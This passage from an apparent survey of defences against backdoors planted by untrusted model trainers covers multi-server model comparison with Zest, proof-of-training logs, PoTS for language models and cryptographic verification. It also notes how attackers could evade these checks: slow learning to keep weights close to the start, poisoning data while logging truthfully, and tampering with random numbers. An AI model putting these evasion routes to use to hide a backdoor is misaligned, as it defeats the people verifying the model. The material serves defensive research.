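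Honest servers return slightly different models because of random data order and hardware noise, but these models should behave alike. A server that also trains a backdoor should return a model that behaves differently, so the customer can look for a backdoor without assuming what the trigger looks like.

Jia and colleagues measure the distances between models with Zest, a method that hides parts of reference images and compares how the models' outputs depend on the parts still visible. Sixteen servers give 120 pairs of models. If eight servers are honest, 28 of those pairs come from two honest servers. The customer sorts all the distances and finds the 28 consecutive values with the smallest spread. A statistical test then checks whether enough of the main server's distances belong to that group.

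Jia and colleagues assume that malicious servers don't cooperate or use identical backdoors, and that the customer knows at least what minimum share of the servers is honest. Accuracy above 95% required about six honest servers, whether the pool had eight servers or 22. Three servers, two of them honest, were enough when the customer gave each server the same task five times.

In the main tests, eight servers were honest and eight each planted a different backdoor. The attacks were WaNet, BppAttack, two versions of Wasserstein Backdoor, three kinds of BadNets and one other. Over 15 runs, the method caught all 120 malicious servers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones. If WaNet appeared once in each run, detecting it 15 times out of 15 is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 18%. These tests did not include Input-Aware.

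Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the check. A malicious server could evade a comparison of raw weights by learning slowly, which kept its weights close to the starting point. Zest worked even when the attacker knew the reference images and trained the backdoored model to imitate a clean one on them.

Checking m stretches of k steps each with n servers takes m × k × (n − 1) extra training steps, plus the computation needed to compare the models. In the CIFAR-10 setup, a full run has 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. Checking five of them with eight servers would add 70,000 steps to the original 90,000. If an attacker could plant a backdoor in a single stretch, these checks would catch it only 11% of the time. An attacker who had to poison 20 of the 45 stretches would escape all five checks only about 4% of the time, provided the main server couldn't identify which stretches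 would be checked. Jia and colleagues expect attackers to have to poison the training repeatedly, because backdoors tend to fade when later training doesn't reinforce them.

The customer also chooses the starting weights, which would prevent the trainer from tampering with them as in the random-feature backdoors. But the method doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model or hires the trainer to design the training as well as run it.

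### Proof of training

Another approach is to make the trainer prove what it did. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), the trainer hands over a log of the run with the weights saved at intervals. A verifier reruns some segments to see whether they lead to nearly the same weights. Rerunning takes a lot of compute, so the verifier does this for only a small share of the log and checks the rest with tests that need less compute. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that the trainer commit to the data and settings before starting, which makes it harder to invent a log that fits the final weights.

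*PoTS* (2025) presents a version for language models that alternates training steps with verification steps, so that the verifier can catch a backdoor early. To save work, the verifier examines only the final layers.

Cryptographic proofs could show that the trainer followed a public algorithm without anyone rerunning it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that most early work covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, and that researchers long considered such proofs impractical for large neural networks. Jia and colleagues say they still require too much computation for deep learning. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because an attacker can plant the Fourier backdoor by tampering with those alone.

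A valid proof shows only that the trainer carried out the declared training. WaNet needs only altered data, so a trainer who chose the dataset could log the run truthfully and still pass the check. To guard against this, the customer would have to supply or inspect the dataset. Input-Aware would be harder to disguise, because a truthful log would include the second network that generates the triggers.
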